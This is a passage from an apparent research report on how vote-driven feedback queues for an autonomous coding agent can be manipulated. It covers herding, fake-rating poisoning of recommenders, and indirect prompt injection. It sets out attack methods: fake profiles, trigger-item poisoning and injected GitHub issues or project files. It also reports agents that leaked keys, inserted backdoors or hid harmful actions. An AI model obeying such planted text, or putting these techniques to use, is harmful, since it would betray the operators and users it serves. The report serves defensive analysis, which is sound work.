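In a much larger companion experiment, a script downloaded 4,823 packages 100 times each, and Shen and colleagues compared them with 19,142 untreated packages. The typical treated package gained about 75 downloads over the typical untreated one, roughly what the script had added, and the gap stayed at 72 to 75 for four months. For a typical package, the 95% confidence interval excludes an effect of more than 0.1 extra downloads a day. The average effect is much less certain because a few hugely popular packages dominate it, and its interval extends to 4,211 extra downloads a day. The experiment is therefore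 good evidence that fake downloads don't lead to more real ones for most packages, but only weak evidence about whether they might make a rare package take off.

The number of votes or stars added doesn't explain why the GitHub result differs from the voting experiments, since one vote shifted scores on the news site while 69 stars had no measurable effect on GitHub. Size may still matter at the scale of a commercial campaign, which, for ethical reasons, Shen and colleagues did not test. Their boost was also brief. By a later check, the typical package with bought stars had fallen from about 70 stars to 22, probably because GitHub had removed the bought ones.

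Position on the page explains more of the difference between Reddit and GitHub. An up-vote on Reddit moves a post up the page, where more people see it, whereas these stars were too few to get a package onto GitHub's list of trending projects. New packages also have few visitors, so hardly anyone would have seen the stars.

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, separated the effect of position from that of displayed votes. They showed 585 Reddit users in the United States screenshots of ten popular posts and asked which they would like to read. They rotated the same posts through the ten positions and found that a post in the lower half had about 40% lower odds of selection than one at the top. Showing or hiding the numbers of votes and comments made no detectable difference. Only 27 participants said that position had influenced them. Every post had already made the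 site's popular page, so readers may have learned little from the counts, and choosing what to read differs from voting. Position also can't explain every effect of visible votes, because the extra up-vote on the news site affected later votes without changing the order of anything on the page.

Shen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that people have a reason to look at the code and documentation because a bad package can break their project, whereas a wrong vote has no consequences for the voter. Muchnik and colleagues' results from the news site offer some support. They found herding on politics, culture and business but detected none on IT or economics, where readers may be better able to judge a comment for themselves. However, they also detected none on "fun", which is hard to explain by expertise.

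Voting on a GitHub issue falls in between. The subject is technical, which should weaken herding, but a thumbs-up takes as little effort as a Reddit vote and doesn't commit the voter to using the result. The Reddit experiment is probably the better guide if the project sorts issues by votes, but herding should be weaker if it sorts them by date.

### Who posts at all

Even without herding, votes would reflect only the people who cast them. Glenski and Weninger cite a rule of thumb that 90% of a site's users only read, 9% vote or edit, and 1% write something new. A small group can be representative, but people choose whether to post, often for reasons connected to what they have to say.

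Researchers can rarely measure the resulting error because they don't know what the silent majority thinks. Academic conferences are an exception, since the full distribution of review scores is available for comparison. *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (2025) compared that distribution with the scores that authors reported on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and found that the reported scores were higher overall. Authors were more likely to post if their papers had been accepted. Among rejected authors, those with high scores posted more than those with low scores, and authors close to the acceptance threshold were especially likely to post.

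App reviews and social media posts, which developers also use to plan releases, have the same weakness, although the direction of the error may differ. Someone who tried a program, found it useless and left has less reason to open an issue than someone who relies on it and has just lost a favourite feature.

Suppose 1,000 people use an agent and 100 of them dislike its new default setting. If 20% of those people post about it, but only 1% of the other 900 do, the forum gets 20 complaints and 9 messages of support. More than two-thirds of the posts oppose a change that 90% of users accept. Collecting more posts from the same forum or using a better formula to count them doesn't fix this. An operator would need information from people who didn't volunteer it, such as usage records or a survey of randomly chosen users.

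### Language models and displayed counts

An agent that only sorts requests by votes repeats the voters' mistakes. One that also reads the arguments might correct them, if seeing the vote count doesn't change how it judges the text.

Reddit Answers is a public search tool that writes answers from Reddit discussions. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments it used with the rest of the same threads. The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It also favoured formal, directive writing over personal experience, which would be a problem for an agent reading bug reports. The audit doesn't show whether prominence itself caused the selection, because voters and the tool may both have favoured the same comments for their quality.

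Hashemi and colleagues tested the effect of visible counts directly by repeating the Music Lab experiment with 13 language models. Each model simulated 12,960 listeners with different tastes and backgrounds. Each listener saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. As in the original experiment, some worlds showed how many earlier listeners had recommended each song, and some also sorted the songs by that count.

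All 13 models followed the visible counts. When the songs and their counts appeared in random order, the models' recommendations moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's downloads had in the original experiment. With a ranked list, they moved about four times as far. In the ranked worlds, the first 30 listeners' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did, for every model. The models also did not tend to recover as people did. With a ranked list, the match between their recommendations and their independent choices barely changed on average between the two halves.

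More capable models were swayed less. With a ranked list, GPT-5 moved about as far from its independent choices as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, moved more than eight times as far as people. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its distance from independent choices was −0.85 with a ranked list and −0.55 without. Newer models may therefore be less easily swayed, although Hashemi and colleagues found that models that herded less did not necessarily recover from herding. The comparison with people is rough, because people heard the songs and the models only read the words.

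When no vote counts were visible, most of the models chose about equally from all parts of the list, whereas people strongly favoured certain positions. Together with Chan and colleagues' result, this suggests that hiding the counts would protect a model more than it would protect a human reader.

Tests with right and wrong answers show that following others can make a model less accurate:

- **Other models' answers.** Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, let models reconsider an answer after reading messages from six peers. The models changed their answer 25% of the time when no peer took a position and 35% when all six did. Unanimous wrong peers did more harm than unanimous right peers did good.
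- **False majorities.** *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added false claims that most people preferred the wrong answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points on four sets of human preferences. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were about as easily swayed on preferences but held up better on questions of fact.
- **Popularity labels.** In an example from *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correctly chose the best product, then switched to a worse one after the researchers gave it a fake "Amazon's Choice" label.

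An agent can run the code to check a fact such as whether a bug exists, whatever the vote count. But whether a feature is worth building depends partly on how many people want it, so the agent should give the vote count some weight.

A model that up-voted every request without judging it would also be unaffected by the first vote, and an operator who checked only for herding would give it a perfect score. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical model, which always cooperates whether or not it believes that cooperation is worthwhile. The paper also reports tests of real models on 30 tasks based on classic social experiments. The best model scored 0.85 at predicting the direction of an effect on people, but only 0.45 at reproducing the effect when it played the participants. A model's statements about the influence of votes may therefore be a poor guide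 to how it acts when shown votes.

A better check is to give an agent the same requests, including some it ought to reject, several times with different vote counts and see whether its plan changes. Shen and colleagues propose a similar experiment for coding agents that choose packages, in which researchers vary the stars and downloads. If the counts matter too much, the operator can have the model assess each request before it sees the votes, then use the votes as a measure of demand. The votes would then no longer influence how the model reads the text, but they would still influence which requests reach it.

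## Studies of fake ratings in recommender systems

The herding experiments mostly added a vote or two and watched how honest people responded, but an organised attacker can add hundreds. Most research on attacks of that size concerns recommender systems for films, books and products. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have attacked copies of these systems by adding fake users. Their set-up is the closest established match to an agent's queue of suggestions. In both, strangers supply the ratings and a fixed procedure turns them into a short list. The attacker can't change the procedure but can open accounts and rate things.

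This form of feedback poisoning is called shilling. The attacker creates fake profiles, each an account with a list of ratings. A push attack gives a target item the highest rating so that more people see it, and a nuke attack gives it the lowest rating so that fewer do. The other ratings in the profile make the account look like a real person's, and in many systems they also determine whose recommendations it can influence.

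### Five fake readers

The simplest recommenders find a user's nearest neighbours, the people with the most similar past ratings, and predict that the user will like what those people liked. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) illustrates an attack on this method with an imaginary book site. Alice has rated four books on a scale from 0 to 1, and the site has to predict her rating of a book by Eve. The table shows the three of the seven honest users who are most similar to Alice, and two of the five fake profiles that Eve adds. Similarity is a correlation, where 1 means two people's ratings rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated.

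| Profile | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Eve's book | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ? | |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Fake 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fake 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.97 |

If the site consults only the nearest neighbour, it uses User 3 before the attack and predicts 0.0. Afterwards the nearest neighbour is Fake 1, and the prediction is 1.0. Consulting three neighbours and weighting their ratings by similarity helps only a little:

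before: (0.97 × 0.0 + 0.87 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.2) / (0.97 + 0.87 + 0.33) = 0.11

after: (1.00 × 1.0 + 0.97 × 1.0 + 0.97 × 0.0) / (1.00 + 0.97 + 0.97) = 0.67

The same fakes fail against an item-based recommender, which compares books instead of people. It predicts Alice's rating of Eve's book from her ratings of books that other users rated in a similar pattern, so Eve has to make her book's ratings resemble those of a book that Alice loves. In a second example, five fakes give top marks to Eve's book and to every book that Alice likes, which raises the similarity between Eve's book and Alice's favourite from −0.78 to 0.77.

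### Attacks that need less knowledge

Eve had to know other people's exact ratings, which real attackers rarely do. The classic attacks get by with less:

- In a random attack, the fake profile rates other items at random, around the average rating for the whole site.
- In an average attack, it rates each item close to that item's own average, which many sites display.
- In a bandwagon attack, it gives top marks to best-sellers. So many people have rated these that the profile resembles a large part of the public.
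- In a segment attack, it gives top marks to the favourites of one group, such as horror fans, and low marks to everything else.

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested the random and average attacks on a copy of the ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group runs. The copy covered 7,463 users and 3,404 films, and the attacks promoted 22 films at once. The table shows how much the predicted ratings of those films rose on a five-point scale.

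| Fake profiles | Random, user-based | Average, user-based | Random, item-based | Average, item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

Before the attack, the user-based recommender's top 40 suggestions for a typical user contained about half a target film on average. Adding 100 average-attack profiles raised this to about 11. The item-based recommender was much more resistant, staying below one target film per list in every push attack. Random profiles meant to make it suggest the films less often had the opposite effect, for reasons Lam and Riedl could not fully explain.

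Films with the fewest ratings were the easiest to promote on the user-based lists. Lam and Riedl therefore suggested seeding new items with ratings from critics or trusted volunteers. An agent's operator could similarly ask a few known users to vote on each new request, since every request starts with few or no votes.

*Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) showed that item-based recommenders have their own weakness, the segment attack. The attack was aimed at people who had rated at least three of five well-known horror films highly. Fake profiles amounting to 1% of a 943-user dataset, about nine accounts, were enough to put the target film on many of those people's lists, while other users saw it much less often. The attacker needed only a public list of popular horror films.

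### How many fakes later attacks needed

Later recommenders stopped comparing neighbours. Matrix factorisation describes each user and item with a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together, while neural recommenders combine the lists with a neural network. Attackers also moved from recipes like those above to training a stand-in model on public ratings and using software to search for the fake ratings that raised the target most. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) describes this shift.

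Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) applied this method to neural recommenders in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*. They added roughly 300 fake users to a MovieLens dataset of about 6,000 real ones, an increase of 5%. A randomly chosen film then appeared in the recommendation lists of 0.99% of real users, about 1.2 times the best result from older attacks. On data from the music site Last.fm, the same share of fake users increased the number of users who were shown unpopular items about 53-fold, from a very low starting point.

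These results look weaker than those Lam and Riedl got with 100 profiles, probably in large part because Huang and colleagues limited each fake profile to a small number of ratings to keep it hidden. The early fakes rated every film on the site, so an operator could spot them by the number of ratings alone.

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most published attacks still needed fake accounts amounting to at least 1% of users, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. The paper's own attack first promotes a "trigger" item that the intended audience already tends to like, then has the fake accounts choose the trigger and the target item together so that the recommender associates them.

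Mao and colleagues tested an attack against matrix factorisation on an Amazon book dataset of about 22,000 users. Adding five fake users raised the share of real users who saw the target item in their top 20 from zero to 0.4%, and adding ten raised it to 1.1%. An older attack, tested for comparison, had no effect with either number. Their result on MovieLens is less clear. Three fake users raised the share from 5.4% to 6.5%, but two runs without any fake users differed by half a percentage point.

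*A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems*, a 2024 survey, notes that some attacks can work with a single fake profile. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of safety, even on a large site.

### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders give every item a short code and train a language model to generate the code of the item a user will want next. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, added fake histories to the training data of one such recommender, built on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The last two items in each fake history were a popular item, which served as the trigger, and then the target. The attack was meant to work only on people who had just chosen the trigger.

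When 0.5% of the histories were fake, the share of targeted users who saw the promoted item in their top ten rose by 37 percentage points for Amazon's industrial products, 22 for office products and 23 for short videos. In one test, a metal clamp went from outside the top 50 suggestions to first place for a shopper whose latest item was a digital caliper. Most of the effect came from pairing the promoted item with the trigger. On the industrial data, fake histories without the trigger raised the share by only 0.1 points, even when there were twice as many. Suggestions to everyone else hardly changed, so an operator would have had little reason to investigate.

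Other recommenders read the titles and descriptions of items, so an attacker can rewrite that text instead of inventing users. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) says this takes far fewer resources than creating fake profiles. It works without inside access, and text written to mislead one model often misleads others. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) describes attacks in which a language model changes at most about 10% of a description and keeps its meaning close to the original. The model adds emotive words, borrows phrases from similar items, or both. *CheatAgent* (2025) reports that slight changes to the text in a recommender's prompt also mislead it on three real-world datasets.

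Many earlier text attacks assumed that the attacker could see the recommender's model or its hidden instructions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, dropped that assumption. They sent the recommender a limited number of queries, used the answers to train an imitation of it, and tried out new wording on the imitation. Combining the best wording with a few fake accounts promoted unpopular items better than rival attacks did. They also point out that the older method of imitating popular titles often misdescribes the item so badly that users or moderators notice.

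The text attacks may matter more than the fake profiles for an agent's queue. Whoever opens an issue also writes its description, so an attacker needs only one account, and counting accounts more carefully won't help. However, these recommenders read text to rank products, not to judge whether a request was sensible, which an operator can ask an agent to do.

### What happens on live platforms

All these experiments ran offline on saved data. The researchers added fakes to a dataset, trained or ran a recommender, and counted how often the target appeared. This method shows what fakes can do once they are in the data, but not how hard it is to get them there. Mao and colleagues say their results don't account for the cost of registering accounts or for a platform's bot and fraud detection.

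Offline tests can understate the damage from fake ratings. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people adjusted their own ratings towards a manipulated prediction, so a successful attack may lead honest users to shift their ratings in the attacker's favour. Attacks that work offline may be rare in practice, however. When a long-standing MovieLens user suspected that people were shilling new films, Lam and Riedl searched for signs of it and found none.

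The best evidence from a live system comes from GitHub, where people pay for stars. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched the site's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 and flagged 6.0 million of 326 million stars as suspected fakes. They identified fake-star campaigns in 18,617 repositories, the pages where projects keep their code, and about 301,000 accounts took part. Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of the stars given in a month. But at the peak, in July 2024, one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign.

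In July 2024, He and colleagues searched the web for sellers of GitHub stars and found prices from $0.10 to $2.00 per star, minimum orders of 20 to 100 stars, and promised delivery times from instant to 30 days. Some GitHub users also trade stars with one another, and some projects have offered gifts for them. Similar practices existed long before GitHub. Lam and Riedl mention that eBay sellers bought good feedback and that Sony attributed film quotes to critics who didn't exist.

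At these prices, the 21 fake accounts that could overturn a 40-vote lead would cost about $2 to $42, ignoring any minimum order. The price list covers stars, not votes on issues, but a thumbs-up also takes one click from the same kind of account, so a similar price seems likely.

Most of the campaigns seem to have promoted malware. About 90% of the repositories had disappeared from GitHub, and many had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Among those still online, AI-related projects were the largest group that looked legitimate.

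Fake stars attracted few real ones. In He and colleagues' statistical model, a 1% rise in a repository's fake stars was associated with a 0.07% rise in its real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with a 1% rise in real stars. After two months the association turned negative. These correlations may not be causal, since a careless developer might both buy stars and neglect the project, but they fit the experiment in which purchased stars had no detectable effect on downloads. Only 78 of the repositories reached GitHub's trending list.

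This is little reassurance to an operator. A fake star is useful only if it gets someone to look at the project or counts in GitHub's own ranking, whereas a fake vote in an agent's queue works without influencing any person, because a script adds it to the total.

### Detecting the fakes

Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of fake ratings. In Lam and Riedl's experiments, the recommender's average error rose by at most 0.023 points on the five-point scale, even when target films filled more than a quarter of people's lists. Detectors therefore check accounts for unusual behaviour, such as ratings that follow a formula.

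Attackers try to avoid detection by imitating normal users. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) describes fake profiles that include items taken from real users' profiles. Huang and colleagues trained a detector on statistical features of honest and fake ratings. It reliably caught older kinds of fake users but classified about 30% of those created by Huang and colleagues' own attack as normal.

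Zhang and colleagues' fakes were even harder to detect. An established shilling detector, set to wrongly flag 1% of honest users, flagged between 0% and 1.2% of the fakes, so it worked about as well as choosing accounts at random. On a site with 20,000 honest users and 100 such fakes, banning every flagged account would remove 200 honest users and at most one fake.

Fake profiles used to be easier to detect because their written reviews were often poor. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to write better reviews, which made the fake profiles harder to detect and more effective. According to *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), traditional defences follow rules drawn from known attacks and often miss text written by language models.

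He and colleagues looked for two patterns of fake starring on GitHub. One is an account that stars a single repository and then becomes inactive. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more repositories, with at least half of the group starring each repository within 30 days. Sellers of fake stars who promise quick delivery can hardly avoid the second pattern. The method found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign already exposed by other researchers. Its false-positive rate is unknown, because nobody can check whether a given star is genuine. Still, 57% of the accounts it linked to campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 3.5% of ordinary accounts that star repositories.

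The method would miss an attack on a small queue. It ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspect stars, partly because sellers often sell stars in batches of that size, and 21 accounts fall far below this limit. Lowering the limit would flag more honest groups, such as students whose teacher asked them to try a project. Some fake accounts also star popular projects to hide what they are doing, and about 15% of the campaign accounts had a realistic mix of activity that included writing code.

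An operator may learn more from what accounts do besides voting. Hao He and colleagues found that accounts in fake-star campaigns on GitHub rarely opened issues or wrote comments, which are harder to fake than a click. But their data end in 2024, and language models have made plausible comments easy to produce. An operator who gives extra weight to people who comment would probably be somewhat better protected for a while, but honest users who only vote would have less influence.

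### From a film site to an agent's queue

The percentages in this research don't apply to a forum queue. Twenty-one fakes would be 0.3% of the users in Lam and Riedl's copy of MovieLens, but a third of the voters in a queue where 40 honest people have voted. A plain vote count is also easier to attack because it doesn't compare people's tastes. The fakes only have to vote for the target, without adding best-sellers or horror films to their profiles, and a script that receives only vote totals can't check for suspicious patterns.

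Fake feedback can also lead an agent, the only reader of its queue, to make a code change that all its users then receive, whereas a push attack on a film site usually reaches a fraction of the users, each of whom can ignore the suggestion. A film site can remove most of the effect by deleting the fake profiles and retraining its recommender, but deleting fake votes doesn't undo a code change the agent has already made. By then, the agent may have built other changes on top of it.

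Unlike a nearest-neighbour recommender, which can't read a book and notice that it is bad, an agent like yoyo can read a proposal, test it and turn it down. A plainly harmful request should therefore fail however many accounts support it. This protection is weaker when a request is reasonable in itself but mainly serves the person who made it. For example, a company could request that its own package become the default, describe the package's real advantages and buy a few dollars' worth of votes for the request. The agent would find working code, passing tests and apparent demand.

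## Tests of agents that read hostile web content

Fake votes can get a post in front of an agent, but the agent can still refuse the request in it. An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection tries to control that decision, and needs only one account to try.

### How text becomes a command

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the task and the forum post that the agent has just opened as one long sequence of text, and it predicts what should come next. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to treat them differently, but nothing enforces this learned behavior. Ordinary software, such as yoyo's selection script, can copy an issue without ever acting on the instructions in it, but a model has been trained extensively to follow instructions, so it may respond to a sentence phrased as an instruction, wherever it appears.

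In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues tested attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. In one test, text in the middle of a Wikipedia article made a search application that used GPT-4 run a search, which returned a second text with further instructions. Length limits offer less protection against attacks in stages like this. For example, yoyo's 500-character limit on issues leaves enough room to direct an agent with web access to a longer page. Another attack worked even though the planted text was encoded, so a filter looking for suspicious words would probably have missed it.

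### The parts of a test

A test of such attacks needs a task from the user, planted content, a goal for the attacker and a way to score the result. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and one of the emails is a fake advertisement with planted instructions. The attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack succeeds if the assistant does both without hinting at it in its reply.

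Early benchmarks used fixed collections of attacks and simulated tools. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of these, InjecAgent, agents based on GPT-4 did what the attacker wanted in 24% of cases. AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests in four simulated settings. It also records whether the agent still completes the user's task, because an agent could avoid attacks by ignoring all its email, which would make it useless.

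A fixed collection of attacks goes out of date as developers train agents against them. Public contests avoid this by paying people to invent new ones.

### What contestants achieved

The email scenario comes from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. They could see the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper limit for a single exchange.

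An attempt was one conversation in which a participant tried a planted text on one model. All 13 models failed in some attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding agents had the lowest average failure rate, 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for agents that call other tools.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 conversations, or 3.2%. But they saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate among submissions is 12.8%.

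The scoring also made the rates lower than they would be for an agent that works unattended. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then concealed it in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time and concealed it in roughly half of those cases. The 16% figure is more relevant to an agent like yoyo, because nobody reads its replies while it works through the night.

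*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger contest that covered both direct and indirect attacks. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct attacks, which participants typed to the agent themselves. The contest's 62,000 successes are only 3.4% of 1.8 million, so these averages must use a different base. When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, most models failed nearly every test within ten tries.

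### Rates for recent models

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains several tests with very different results. The table shows the rates without the company's filters for injected text.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | One attempt | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
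|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark of contest attacks | One existing attack | 0.1% | – |
| Coding, older automated attacker | One of 200 tries per scenario | 9.3% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, newer automated attacker | One of 200 tries per scenario | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Web browsing | One of 10 tries per scenario | 2.6% | 10 of 110 |

On the first test, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Fable 5.1. The chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. An operator's choice of model therefore greatly affects the risk of a successful attack.

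The two coding tests use Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack. Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models in the same 40 scenarios used in the test, which favours the attacker. The newer version was trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Claude Opus 5, the older version succeeded in 2.7% of attempts and the newer one in 90.9%. Both versions faced the same model and scenarios, so a low success rate may only mean that the attacker was weak.

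Something similar may have happened with the benchmark of contest attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%. The September system card gives it as 4.8%, after Gray Swan's benchmark had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Part of the rise could come from another change to the test, which let an older model answer some requests.

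Claude Opus 4.8, the older model, also explains most of Fable 5.1's poor coding results. When Anthropic's safety software flags a request as possible hacking, it can pass the request to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the two coding tests came through Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which numbered 369 in the older test and 2,826 in the newer one. But an attacker doesn't care which model fails, and an operator who rents a model may not know which one answered.

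Newer models aren't always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards blocked fewer injections than before, and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed similar setbacks. More recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

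### Public issues that redirected coding agents

Contest scenarios are invented, but security researchers have also redirected real coding agents with posts on GitHub. The researchers attacked test projects or reported what they found, so these cases show that the attacks are possible but don't show how often criminals use them.

In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner targeted agents that use GitHub's official connector for language models by posting an issue in a public repository. An agent that read the issue while working for the repository's owner could be led to collect and publish private information about the owner. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the leak to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out.

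The security firm Trail of Bits showed in August 2025 that an issue could also corrupt the code an agent writes. The firm wrote an issue that looked like an ordinary request but contained instructions that a maintainer would not see on the page. When the maintainer assigned it to GitHub's Copilot agent, the agent proposed a change that included a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to get in. This is the closest of the cases to a harmful update, but a person still had to approve Copilot's change, while yoyo commits its own.

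In the "Comment and Control" attack, which became public in April 2026, Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University found that titles, issues and comments could make three popular agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal passwords and access keys. No maintainer had to start the agent. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points out that these workflows start automatically when somebody opens an issue or proposes a code change. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's agent, whose job was to review code for security problems, ran the attacker's commands and then listed the stolen credentials among its findings, where the attacker could read them on GitHub.

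The GitLost attack of July 2026 looked even more like normal feedback. Levi's *GitLost* describes an issue that appeared to be a sales executive's request after a customer meeting. A GitHub workflow passed it to an agent, which copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. GitHub had protections against this, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings. The agent had permission to read every repository in the organisation and to post public comments. If it had been able to read only the public repository, it would have had no private files to leak. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) stresses that the workflow was misconfigured.

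Isbarov and colleagues tested this kind of attack more systematically. Their software creates a temporary GitHub repository, runs a real workflow in it, plants the attack and checks what happened. They tried 11 attack scenarios on five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one severe attack, and all five runs of each scenario on GitHub gave the same result. Such workflows are common. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent.

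The most serious attacks used the project file that many coding agents load as standing instructions, rather than the wording of an issue, which leading models increasingly resist. An outsider can propose a code change that includes such a file. If the workflow copies the proposed files into place before the agent starts, the agent treats the outsider's file as the operator's instructions. Training a model to distrust strangers doesn't help if the software presents a stranger's text as the operator's. yoyo's memory summary, which the software puts into every prompt, has a similar status.

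Isbarov and colleagues also checked whether simulated tests would have predicted their results. Of the 69 attack routes they compared, 14 worked on GitHub. AgentDojo's simulation identified four of the 14 and raised eight false alarms. InjecAgent and another simulator, ToolEmu, found none. The simulated tools returned nothing where a real command would have returned a working password. These simulators were not designed to imitate GitHub, but an operator who relied on them would have missed ten working routes.

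### Twenty hostile posts a day

A small success rate adds up when an agent reads posts every day. If each hostile post succeeds with probability p and the agent reads n of them, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided that the attempts are independent. With 20 hostile posts a day, the results are as follows.

| Success rate per post | Chance of at least one success in a day | In 30 days |
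|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 2.5% | 40% | Over 99.9% |

The first rate is Fable 5.1's result on the contest benchmark, the second is Opus 4.5's in the contest itself, and the third is the contest average for coding agents. The 20 posts are an assumption, and n is the number of posts the agent reads, not the number people write. Yoyo would read at most six issues a day from non-sponsors, at two per session and three sessions a day. If all six were hostile and each had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the risk of at least one success over 30 days would be 59%. Comments and forum discussions would add to that risk.

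In practice, attempts are not independent. Some combinations of model and task fail easily and others hardly ever do, so the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts. In the Shade tests, the older attacker succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts on Opus 5. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 200 tries would have broken nearly all 40 scenarios, but only 27 were broken. For Claude Sonnet 5, a rate of 0.3% implies about 18 broken scenarios, while the actual number was seven.

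An older result has the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in a test with a graphical interface. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 98% after 20 attempts, but it was only 78.6% after 200.

The 0.5% average could come from attacks that succeed 5% of the time against one agent in ten and never against the other nine. An operator who doesn't know which kind they have would then face a 10% risk of a successful attack over 30 days, instead of 95%. But for anyone with the vulnerable kind, a successful attack would be almost certain, and all copies with the same model and set-up are likely to share the weakness.

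The formula is also too optimistic because attackers can learn from failure by rehearsing on a private copy of yoyo. At a 0.5% success rate, finding a post that works takes 200 tries on average. That would cost roughly $600 to $1,600 at $3 to $8 per session, or less if the attacker ran only the planning step. None of the failures would appear in the real project. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT models. The first post to reach the real agent could therefore have about an even chance of working, although the agent's memory and that day's other issues would differ from the rehearsal.

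A working attack can often be reused in other scenarios and against other models. In the contest, 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Of the attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. Attacks that worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A careful attacker would therefore test attacks on the strongest model available.

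### Marking, training and filtering

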